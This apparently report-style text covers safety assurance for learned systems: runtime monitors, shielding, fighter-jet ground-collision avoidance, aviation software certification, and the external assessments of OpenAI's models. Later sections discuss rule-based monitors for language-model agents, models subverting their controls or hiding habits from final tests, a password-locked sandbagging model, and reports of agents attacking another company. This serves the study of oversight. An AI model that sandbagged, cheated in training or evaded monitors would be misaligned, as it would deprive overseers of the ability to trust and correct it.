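Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, a name that Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace to a 1998 paper by Seto and others. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement already used in the Boeing 777, which runs a sophisticated controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

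The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into guidance for unmanned aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. Four trusted parts surround an untrusted one, which may be a neural network. An input manager rejects impossible sensor values and checks that independent measurements agree. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits. A recovery function supplies safe commands. The monitor alone controls a switch that connects either the untrusted part or the recovery function to the aircraft.

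The monitor switches control away from the network when the aircraft crosses an inner limit. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the system has failed. The gap between the limits must leave enough time to read the sensors, recognise the danger, switch control and carry out the recovery. If the aircraft comes back inside the inner limit, the monitor can return control to the network. A wider gap is safer but interrupts more flights unnecessarily, so ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

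The design protects the aircraft only in conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can handle it. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that where either is missing, the designer must build another monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation in those conditions. They add that the trusted parts need the same level of assurance as the function they guard. If avoiding pylons is safety-critical, the manufacturer therefore needs as much rigour as before, but can apply it to a much smaller program.

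Recovery controllers are usually simple because someone has to prove in advance that they are safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Before the system carries out a command, a monitor confirms that a safe backup plan would still exist afterwards. If not, the system rejects the command and follows the last backup plan that passed. The recovery controller can therefore be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The proof still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move, because the monitor has to predict where each plan leads.

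### A different claim to prove

A manufacturer that uses a monitor has to show that the monitor and the recovery are correct and act in time, rather than that the network is safe. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

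This can make the drone's target much easier to test. Suppose the network needs a rescue once in 100 flight hours. That makes about 1,000 rescues in 100,000 hours, so the manufacturer's claim holds if fewer than one rescue in 1,000 fails. About 3,000 rescues without a failure would show this with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that gave 300,000 flight hours for the whole drone. A test team that stages one rescue every two minutes would need 100 hours to do this.

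However, the staged rescues have to resemble the ones the network will need in operation, which depend on how it behaves. A network that rushes at cables from odd angles is harder to save than one that drifts slowly towards walls. The number of collisions also depends on how often the network needs rescuing. If a retrained network needs rescuing ten times as often, a failure rate of one in 1,000 rescues produces ten collisions in 100,000 hours instead of one.

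This complicates one of the main attractions of runtime assurance for agents that change. ASTM intends its design to let manufacturers upgrade the untrusted part after certification with little change to the approval. Doing so is reasonable if the recovery works from every state that any network could bring about. Otherwise, someone has to check how often the recovery has to take over from each new version, and in which states. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design of the untrusted part.

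### When the drone's monitor has to act

For example, a drone is flying towards a pylon at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect that the pylon is too close and start the braking, and in that time the drone covers 0.2 × 10 = 2 metres. It then needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore act at least 12 metres from the pylon. At exactly 12 metres, the drone would stop just as it touched the pylon, so a real design would add a margin.

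At a speed of v m/s, the distance is 0.2v + v²/10 metres. At 3 m/s this is 1.5 metres, so the drone can inspect a pylon from close by if it approaches slowly. A monitor with a fixed 12-metre limit would prevent it from inspecting anything.

The calculation is simple enough for an assessor to check by hand, but small errors in its inputs lead to collisions:

| What differs from the assumptions | When the monitor should have acted | Closing speed at impact if it acts at 12 m |
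|---|---|---|
| A tailwind reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 14.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| The delay is 0.3 seconds | 13 m | 3.2 m/s |
| The sensor reads 1 m too far | A reading of 13 m | 3.2 m/s |
| The obstacle approaches at 5 m/s | 23 m | 11.6 m/s |

Moving obstacles are the hardest to handle because stopping doesn't remove the danger. Even if the inspection drone stops, another drone flying toward it at 5 m/s will hit it unless one of them moves aside.

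The monitor also has to detect the obstacle early enough. If its sensor can detect a thin cable only within 8 metres, the drone cannot safely fly faster than 8 m/s near cables, since 0.2 × 8 + 8²/10 = 8. The manufacturer can measure this detection range for many cables and lighting conditions, which is much easier than measuring collisions, but the tests may not include the cable that is hardest to detect in the operating domain.

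### Correcting commands gradually

A Simplex switch leaves the network alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts it with filters that correct the network's commands gradually. Many filters use a control barrier function, which extends the barrier functions used in proofs. Let h be the drone's spare distance, meaning its distance from the obstacle minus the distance it needs to brake. The drone is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

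dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the spare distance may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it has to shrink. If α is 1 per second, a drone with 20 metres to spare may lose them at up to 20 metres per second, and a drone with 5 metres to spare at up to 5. With nothing to spare it may lose nothing, so h never falls below zero.

If we ignore the delay, the drone's spare distance is h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the pylon. The condition limits its acceleration to 5αh/v − 5. At 10 m/s, with α = 1, the drone may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 30 metres away. At 20 metres it may not accelerate at all, at 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. If the network proposes a command outside the limit, the filter typically substitutes the closest permitted one.

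The flight is smoother, but the drone has to stop accelerating 20 metres away, whereas a switch would wait until 10. A larger α delays the correction. For any α, the guarantee requires that the drone can always carry out some permitted command. If it can brake at only 4 m/s² when the condition requires 5, no such command exists.

### Shielding and its cost

Shielding applies the same idea to a discrete model, in which the agent moves between a limited number of states. A shield blocks any action that might leave the agent unable to avoid harm later, even if the action itself is harmless. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) includes both shielding and switching among the ways a runtime layer can intervene.

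In a simple example, the drone flies along a row of cells that ends at a pylon. At each step, it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and it then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. If it has three free cells ahead and a speed of 2, it could speed up to 3 and use all three cells without a collision. But at the next step it could slow only to 2, so it would hit the pylon. The shield therefore blocks speeding up. It allows the drone to keep its speed, because that leaves one free cell, which is enough to slow to 1 and then stop.

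A computer can work this out before the flight. It starts with a list of all the collision states, then adds any state in which every available action could lead to a state already on the list, and repeats until the list stops growing. During the flight, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a listed state. The calculation doesn't involve the network, so the result holds for any network, including one that is still learning. The difficulty is the number of states, since a model with 100 positions and 10 speeds in each of three dimensions has a billion.

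The shield reduces task performance because it has to allow for the worst case. In the example, if a gust can carry a moving drone one cell further than intended, the shield also has to stop the drone from keeping its speed, because the drone might use up all three cells. The drone must then slow down on every such approach, even if gusts are rare. Training the network with the shield in place can recover some of the lost performance, since the network learns routes that the shield rarely interrupts, but the drone still can't carry out inspections that the shield rules out altogether.

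### The record in fighter aircraft

Aircraft have used this design for more than a decade, with a human pilot as the untrusted part. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it predicts a collision from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It waits until the last moment because, under requirements described by the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, it should activate only when a collision would otherwise follow.

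Before the system entered service, testers flew it for 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If those recoveries were representative and none failed, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 530.

Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. One was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and regained it as the aircraft was recovering. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, a company executive gave the same numbers as a minimum. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.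 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

These rescues are strong evidence that a monitor and a simple manoeuvre can save an aircraft whose main controller has failed. They don't give a failure rate, which would also require counting the times when the system should have acted and didn't. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind, but a count of successes can't confirm that. The record also comes from aircraft flown by trained pilots, who seldom need rescuing. An aircraft flown by a learned network might need rescuing much more often and in stranger situations.

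### Checking the monitor's own code

A monitor is also software, so it can contain bugs. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in Copilot, a language for describing conditions on streams of sensor readings. A compiler translates each description into the C code that runs on the vehicle.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) built CopilotVerifier to check the translation, and describe it in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. For each monitor, the tool tries to prove that the description and the C code raise the same alarms at the same moments. It first proves that the two programs start in matching states, then that one step from any pair of matching states raises the same alarms and leads to another matching pair. Together, the two proofs cover a run of any length. For a thermostat that averages five readings, the second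 proof breaks down into 44 smaller ones, which an automatic solver handles.

The tool found several bugs in Copilot, which its developers have since fixed. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, although Copilot defines it as 0. A rule that relied on the sign of the closing speed could have classified a hovering drone as approaching.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown verified monitors on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. Scott and colleagues also verified a monitor that raises an alarm when another aircraft is too close, or soon will be, both horizontally and vertically. The main proof took less than a second.

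The proofs leave several things unproven. The tool relies on a standard C compiler, Clang, to be correct. By default it also treats decimal arithmetic as a black box, so it can show that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, but not that the answer is accurate after rounding. A late alarm can be as bad as none, but the Langley team used randomised tests, not proofs, as evidence that the monitors stayed within limits on time and memory.

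### Explicit rules for language-model agents

Developers have begun to build similar guards for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools to send messages, change databases or perhaps plan a drone's missions. When the model proposes a call, a separate program checks it against written rules before the call runs. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small programming language for such rules, so that organisations with different tolerance for risk can write their own. Its developers believed it was the first framework to systematically enforce customisable rules while an agent runs.

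*Soteria* (2026) expresses each rule as a logical formula about the sequence of tool calls. For the drone's mission planner, a rule might require the operator to approve a flight plan before any call that starts it. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can continue with a plan that the system has already verified, which works much like a recovery function.

The rules can be incomplete. In *Soteria*, a language model drafts them from the written policy and the tool descriptions. The researchers then check the policy clause by clause and add missing rules by hand, until each enforceable clause about changing something, such as writing to a database, has at least one rule. This checks coverage only of requirements that can be judged from the sequence of tool calls, so a clause that forbids misleading the operator would be very hard to enforce this way.

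*ToolGuardian* (2026) compared fixed logical rules with a language model that judged each case. The fixed rules always give the same answer in the same situation, but the paper warns that the answer can still be wrong. Benchmark checks raised confidence that the rules matched the intended policy in the cases tested, but did not establish that the rules cover every tool or workflow. The language model performed worse without the explicit policy guidance, even though it had the same facts about each case. This is a good reason to keep the policy in a form that people can inspect, whether fixed rules or a language model applies it.

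An assessor needs to know how often such a guard lets a forbidden call through and how often it blocks a legitimate one. If a guard stopped all 500 of 500 forbidden calls, it would probably miss fewer than 0.6% of similar calls. That estimate would not apply to calls to a tool that the developer connected later.

### When the monitor or the recovery fails

A monitor that uses the network's camera fails when the camera does, and it also misses a cable that low sun hides from the network. Auto GCAS similarly takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails, as a former F-16 instructor points out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. After an F-16 crashed near Kunsan, South Korea, in December 2023, investigators concluded that a failed navigation unit had deprived the pilot of the primary flight and navigation instruments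 in bad weather, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. A monitor that relied on the same unit would have lost its inputs at the same moment. The drone's manufacturer can add a separate range sensor, but it still has to show that thin cables don't defeat both the camera and the range sensor.

Monitors also guard only against hazards that somebody specified. For example, a monitor that measures distance will not protect a pedestrian from a loose part that falls off the drone.

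Even when the monitor detects the danger, there may be no safe action to switch to. An F-16 can usually pull up into open air, but a drone under a bridge may have concrete above it, pillars on both sides and traffic below. It can hover only until its battery runs out or a motor fails. Under ASTM's coverage rule, the manufacturer would have to find another way for the drone to recover or keep it out from under the bridge, even if that is the part customers most need to inspect.

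For other agents, stopping can be dangerous. A self-driving car that halts on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. A software agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable, and no recovery function can recall a message the agent has already sent. In such cases the monitor has to check the whole sequence of actions before the agent begins, which requires a model of everything that could go wrong.

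## Records of how the agent was built and trained, and who checks them

The monitor and braking program that guard the drone are conventional software, but an authority still has to decide whether to trust them. In aviation, it does so largely by examining how engineers wrote them. Records of how developers built a system, such as plans, reviews, test logs and lists of known defects, are called process evidence. For a learned component, process evidence also covers where the data came from and what happened during training. Product evidence, such as a proof about the drone's network or a count of its collision-free hours, concerns the finished system.

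Process evidence supports a claim about the product only indirectly. A record that two people checked every training image is evidence about the collision rate only if careful checking reduces collisions.

### How aviation certifies conventional software

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in 2011. Engineers assign the software a level based on how its failure would affect the aircraft, from Level A, where the result could be catastrophic, to Level E, where there would be no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet: 71 at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At Level A, 30 of the objectives require a check by someone other than the person who did the work.

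Many of the objectives concern the links from the system's requirements, through increasingly detailed software requirements, to the code. For the drone's monitor, a high-level requirement might be to brake before the remaining distance becomes too short. A more detailed one would give the formula, 0.2v + v²/10 plus a margin, and how often to calculate it. A reviewer should be able to trace either requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and any line back to the requirement that explains why it exists.

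The developer then writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code they exercise. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if an obstacle is near and either the main or the backup sensor is working", four well-chosen tests are enough, although the three conditions have eight combinations. If no such test reaches some of the code, the developer has either forgotten a requirement or written something nobody asked for.

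All this gives an assessor good reason to believe that the code does what the requirements specify and little else, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Under DO-178C, a developer who meets every Level A objective is still not allowed to list the software in the aircraft's safety analysis as failing once in a billion hours.

### Where the chain breaks for a trained network

The manufacturer can write a high-level requirement for the drone's network, for example that it must detect cables at least 5 mm thick in daylight. The manufacturer then collects a million labelled images, which take the place of detailed requirements describing what a cable looks like. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), explains that engineers cannot readily trace requirements to data in the usual way for functions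 such as perception. Engineers also cannot identify which of the network's weights implement "at least 5 mm thick".

Measuring code coverage doesn't help either. The code that runs a network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, so the test team could exercise nearly all of it with one photograph of an empty sky and still not know how the network handles cables. The old argument that the software has no unintended behaviour therefore fails, because the behaviour is in the weights, and every weight is justified only by having come from training.

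### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation engineers use the term "learning assurance" for the activities meant to replace the broken part of the chain. Agogino and colleagues list the evidence they consider necessary, from the requirements and the choice of algorithm to the integration of the finished model into the aircraft, with checks at each stage.

The work begins with data requirements. The manufacturer has to decide which features of the operating domain matter and collect enough examples across them. If it distinguishes five types of obstacle, four kinds of light, three backgrounds and three speeds, there are 180 combinations. A million images would average about 5,600 per combination, but only a dozen might show thin cables against a low sun. The manufacturer could find that gap before training a network by counting the images for each combination, but the counts would not cover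 a feature it had failed to list, such as frost on the cables.

The data must also be accurate. If the people who label the images overlook the cable in one picture in a hundred, the network learns from those labels to treat a cable as open sky. If the same people label the test images, the test can count that mistake as correct. It is worth having a second team label a sample of the images without seeing the first team's labels, preferably using measurements from another sensor.

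Next, the manufacturer divides the data. The network learns from the training set, and the developers tune it with the validation set. They should not use the test set until the end. Agogino and colleagues want evidence that the test data are independent of the other two sets and that the training process never had access to them. A random split does not make the test data independent, because a million frames at 30 frames per second is only about nine hours of video and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The split puts one frame in the training set and its near-copy in the test set, so a network that has memorised a particular bridge scores well. Keeping all the footage of each bridge in one set avoids this.

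Training records cover the learning algorithm, the settings, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce and the rule for when to stop. If the developers started from a network that someone else had trained, they also need that network's history. Records of failed attempts matter as much as records of the successful one, because an assessor who sees only the successful network's result can't tell whether it passed by luck. Suppose the manufacturer trains 20 networks, none of which is good enough, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the final test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

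The evaluation then compares the network's error on the training data with its error on the test data, which stand in for the unknown conditions of real use. A large difference suggests that the network has memorised examples. The developers also check robustness, which Agogino and colleagues define as keeping the intended behaviour when the input varies within set limits. Agogino and colleagues warn that the usual scores do not translate easily into safety objectives; an average error rate, for example, gives a missed leaf the same weight as a missed cable.

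Finally, someone has to check that the deployed model is the one that passed, since compressing a network for the onboard computer can change its behaviour. Agogino and colleagues recommend measuring performance again on the same test data after compression.

### Proving which model is running

A cryptographic hash can identify a model file. It is a short string calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The assessor records the hash of the converted network, and the drone recalculates it before each flight and does not take off if the two differ. Altered software on the drone could defeat this check by reporting the expected string. Manufacturers can reduce this risk with a security chip that measures the software as it loads.

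A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same. The drone's behaviour also depends on the camera settings, the distance at which the monitor intervenes and the code that turns the network's output into motor commands, so the assessor has to record those too. For a language-model agent, the record includes its standing instructions, the tools it can call and any filters on its inputs or outputs.

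OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the final configuration of GPT-5.5, the version people would use, blocked every verified serious attempt to get round its cyber safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute could not run the tests it needed to verify that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

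If an agent keeps learning, its weights change, and so does their hash. The authority could instead approve a fixed update procedure and require a signed log of every update, but it would then need evidence about every network the procedure might produce, which no existing identity check provides.

### The kinds of learning that the documents leave out

Agogino and colleagues confine their recommendations to feedforward networks (in which information flows in only one direction) that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. They exclude reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their list therefore applies if the drone's network learned by copying human pilots' commands, but not if it learned by flying thousands of simulated missions and losing points for collisions, even if the two networks would be the same size and do the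 same job. They also don't address how much evidence would be sufficient.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. The first version was due to cover supervised learning that finishes before deployment, with reinforcement learning and learning in service left for later versions.

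Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has a broader programme. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The second issue dealt with systems that assist or cooperate with people. The new draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and what EASA calls advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. This scope is much closer to the inspection drone, but EASA does not name learning in service among the additions.

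A concept paper is guidance, but EASA has also begun to write rules. In response to the European Union's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They would apply first to the aviation domains listed in the Act and could later be extended to others.

Reinforcement learning needs different records from supervised learning. In supervised learning, the manufacturer can inspect the data before training starts. A reinforcement learning agent produces much of its own data by acting, so a fixed set of images doesn't describe what it learned from. The records have to cover the simulator, the rewards and what the agent did at different stages of training. For instance, an assessor would want to know whether the simulated drone ever earned rewards by staying clear of every obstacle without inspecting anything.

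### Does a good process produce a reliable product?

The strongest criticism of certifying software by its development process came from a US National Research Council committee in its 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* The committee considered good development practices indispensable, but argued that neither they nor testing could by themselves establish that software was highly dependable. It wanted developers to state exactly which properties mattered and give direct evidence for each. It also complained that data on software failures were too incomplete and unreliable to show which methods worked.

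The limited data available don't settle the question. Analysts working for Britain's Ministry of Defence examined software for the C-130J military transport after it had been certified to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. Using tools that look for errors in code without running it, they found remaining errors, a small proportion of which affected safety, and no clear difference between Level A and Level B software. This is evidence against the idea that Level A's extra objectives reduce errors, but only weakly, because the two levels share nearly all their objectives and a large difference would have been surprising. The number of errors in a program also doesn't determine how often it fails in flight.

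Fatal airliner accidents caused by software that departed from its requirements are extremely rare or absent. Defenders of the standard can cite this record, but it doesn't isolate the standard's effect, because airliners also have redundant systems, experienced suppliers, trained crews and designs that change slowly. A drone start-up could copy the paperwork without having any of these.

Another limit is that a development process can faithfully turn dangerous requirements into code. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The code largely did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous.

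Process records seem useful mainly because they show whether other evidence can be trusted. The committee itself accepted that a rigorous process is needed to preserve the chain of evidence. If nobody kept track of software versions, 300,000 flight hours might be spread across five different networks. If nobody protected the test set, a network might score well only because test data had been used in its training. Poor records are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a claim than excellent records are to accept one.

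### Why learning theory does not supply the missing number

Learning theory has theorems, called generalisation bounds, that turn facts about the training process into a limit on the network's error rate. The simplest applies when training chooses one network from a finite number N of possible networks.

Suppose there are n examples, drawn independently from the same conditions as real use. For any one network fixed in advance, the probability that its error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Training could choose any of the N networks, so we add up this probability for all of them, which gives at most 2Ne^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

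ε = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most ε for all the networks, including the one that training produces.

A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 22.2 million. With one million examples, ε is √11.1, or about 3.3. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of up to 3.3 rules out no possible error rate. The choice of δ hardly matters, since ln(2/δ) is only 3.7 for 95% confidence. To reduce the gap to 0.01, the manufacturer would need about 111 billion independent examples. Even if every video frame counted as independent, filming that many at 30 frames per second would take 117 years.

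The simple bound is so weak because it allows for the worst network that training could have produced, although real training doesn't select networks that way. Researchers have found tighter bounds. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*, obtained an error limit of about 16% for a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups and had a measured error of about 3%. This advanced the theory, but a 16% limit is of little use to a certifier concerned with one collision in 100,000 hours.

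An untouched test set gives a much smaller ε. The finished network is fixed before anyone looks at the test examples, so N is 1, and with a million independent test images ε falls to about 0.0014. If the developers instead tried 20 networks on the same test set and kept the best, N would be 20 and ε would rise only to 0.0018. An accurate count of the attempts lets the assessor make this small correction for the selection, which is a practical reason to record every attempt.

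Even so, the result is an error rate per image. If the network made no mistakes on a million independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At 30 frames per second the drone processes 108,000 frames an hour, so that rate would mean about one mistake every three hours. Most such mistakes would be harmless, because the next frame would correct them. However, the network might miss a thin cable against a low sun in every frame until the drone hits it. The calculation also assumes that the test images resemble those in use, but the drone's decisions affect which images its camera captures. A retrained policy that flies closer to pylons will capture images that are rare in the old test set.

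### What an outside assessor can add

All of these records come from the developer, who wants the certificate. An outside assessor can check whether they are complete, repeat some of the measurements and look for problems that the developer did not want to find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such work as additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

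A favourable report is stronger evidence if the assessor was likely to find any problem and free to disclose it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that training rewarded an agent for deceiving its developers. If an assessor who had an 80% chance of discovering this reports no problem, the reader's estimate should fall to about 5%. If limited access cuts the chance of discovery to 20%, the same report should lower the estimate only to about 17%. Limits on publication have a similar effect. If an assessor with full access has an 80% chance of discovering the problem, but half of such discoveries would be kept secret, a favourable report should lower the estimate only to about 13%.

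Access also raises confidentiality problems, because the developer wants to protect its weights and methods and the assessor wants to protect its tests. A developer that sees the tests can train the model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses cryptographic and hardware-based ways to run an assessor's tests on a developer's model while keeping both confidential. These methods would suit a fixed set of test images but are less suited to an open-ended search through training records, where the assessor often can't know in advance what to ask for.

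Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems pursue hidden aims, argues that records of training must be examined because tests of the final model alone will be insufficient to detect scheming. It proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model that has learned to hide a habit may pass every final test, even if earlier versions displayed the habit openly.

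### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders try something like this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research; METR and Transluce, two nonprofits that evaluate AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, sets out the four claims that they will assess:

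- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Models do not resort to subversion even under demanding tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour).
- No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Only the claim about training rests mainly on process evidence. To support it, Apollo could look for training episodes in which a model subverted its controls and still earned a high reward. If Apollo read 3,000 episodes chosen at random and found none, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 were of this kind. But a run of ten million episodes could still contain nearly 10,000 of them, and nobody knows how many it takes to teach a model to subvert its controls. Apollo would find more of these episodes by searching for suspicious ones than by reading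 at random, provided that its search method can detect them.

The claim about detectable reasoning supports two of the others, because a clean record from red teaming or internal use means little if a model can subvert its controls without leaving signs an assessor would notice. Whether a model's written reasoning reliably contains such signs is a question about evidence from inside the model.

The four agreements differ a good deal in what they allow:

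| Assessor | Subject | Agreed access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Subversion in training, testing and internal use | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | OpenAI chooses which staff may talk to Apollo |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of intermediate versions, training and test episodes, monitoring records | Covers one run; a broader study of monitoring is still under discussion |
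| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Disputes can go to the same committee. A regulator deciding on a licence would presumably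 want the full report too.

Apollo's publication terms are similar. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Without this right, readers couldn't tell whether an assessor had found nothing or had found something it couldn't disclose. METR and Redwood Research had accepted tighter terms in a pilot earlier in 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.

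Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

### The promise of employee-level access

Critics judged these terms against an earlier promise. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

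In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

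Internal messages matter because they can include information that people left out of formal records. For example, an engineer may log that they restarted a training run, but explain in a message to a colleague that the model had found a way to cheat. Mowshowitz makes the related objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Aviation certification routinely includes checking that developers followed their approved plans. The OpenAI assessors study the models and the tests, but leave much of the process that produced them unexamined.

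Time also limits access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Four months is a clear improvement on six days. According to the article, though, OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

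Anthropic's pledge is stronger than the terms OpenAI has agreed to, since an ordinary employee can usually read internal discussions and talk to colleagues without asking permission. But it is only a pledge, and its value to a certifier will also depend on how long the evaluators stay, which records they can search and what they may publish if the company objects.

By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work further. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, even a thorough and entirely favourable report could support only the claim that this part of training did not incentivise subversion. A model can pick up a habit at one stage and keep it through the next, so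 the finished model could still have learned subversion from parts of its training that Apollo didn't see.

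## Evidence from inside the model

Two neural networks that control drones could both stop for every cable on the test range, one because it detects cables and the other because it detects their shadows on the ground. Their flight records would look the same until the first overcast day, when there would be no shadows to detect. White-box evidence, which comes from inside the model, might tell them apart earlier. It would help show whether a collision rate measured on the range applies in the field, but it would not provide the rate itself.

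Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built two language models that differ in this way. Yew is a small model padded with extra layers that do nothing. Cedar is a much larger model trained to imitate the small one unless a password comes before its instructions. Cedar's mistakes closely resemble the small model's until it is given the password, which makes it far more capable.

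Asking the model why it acted isn't enough to establish the cause. A language model that plans the drone's missions might write that the drone turned back because of a cable. That may be true, or it may only be what a sensible pilot would have written. An account of the mechanism can be tested against a prediction that could turn out wrong. If an internal signal for "cable" caused the turn, removing that signal should prevent the turn.

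### What each method measures

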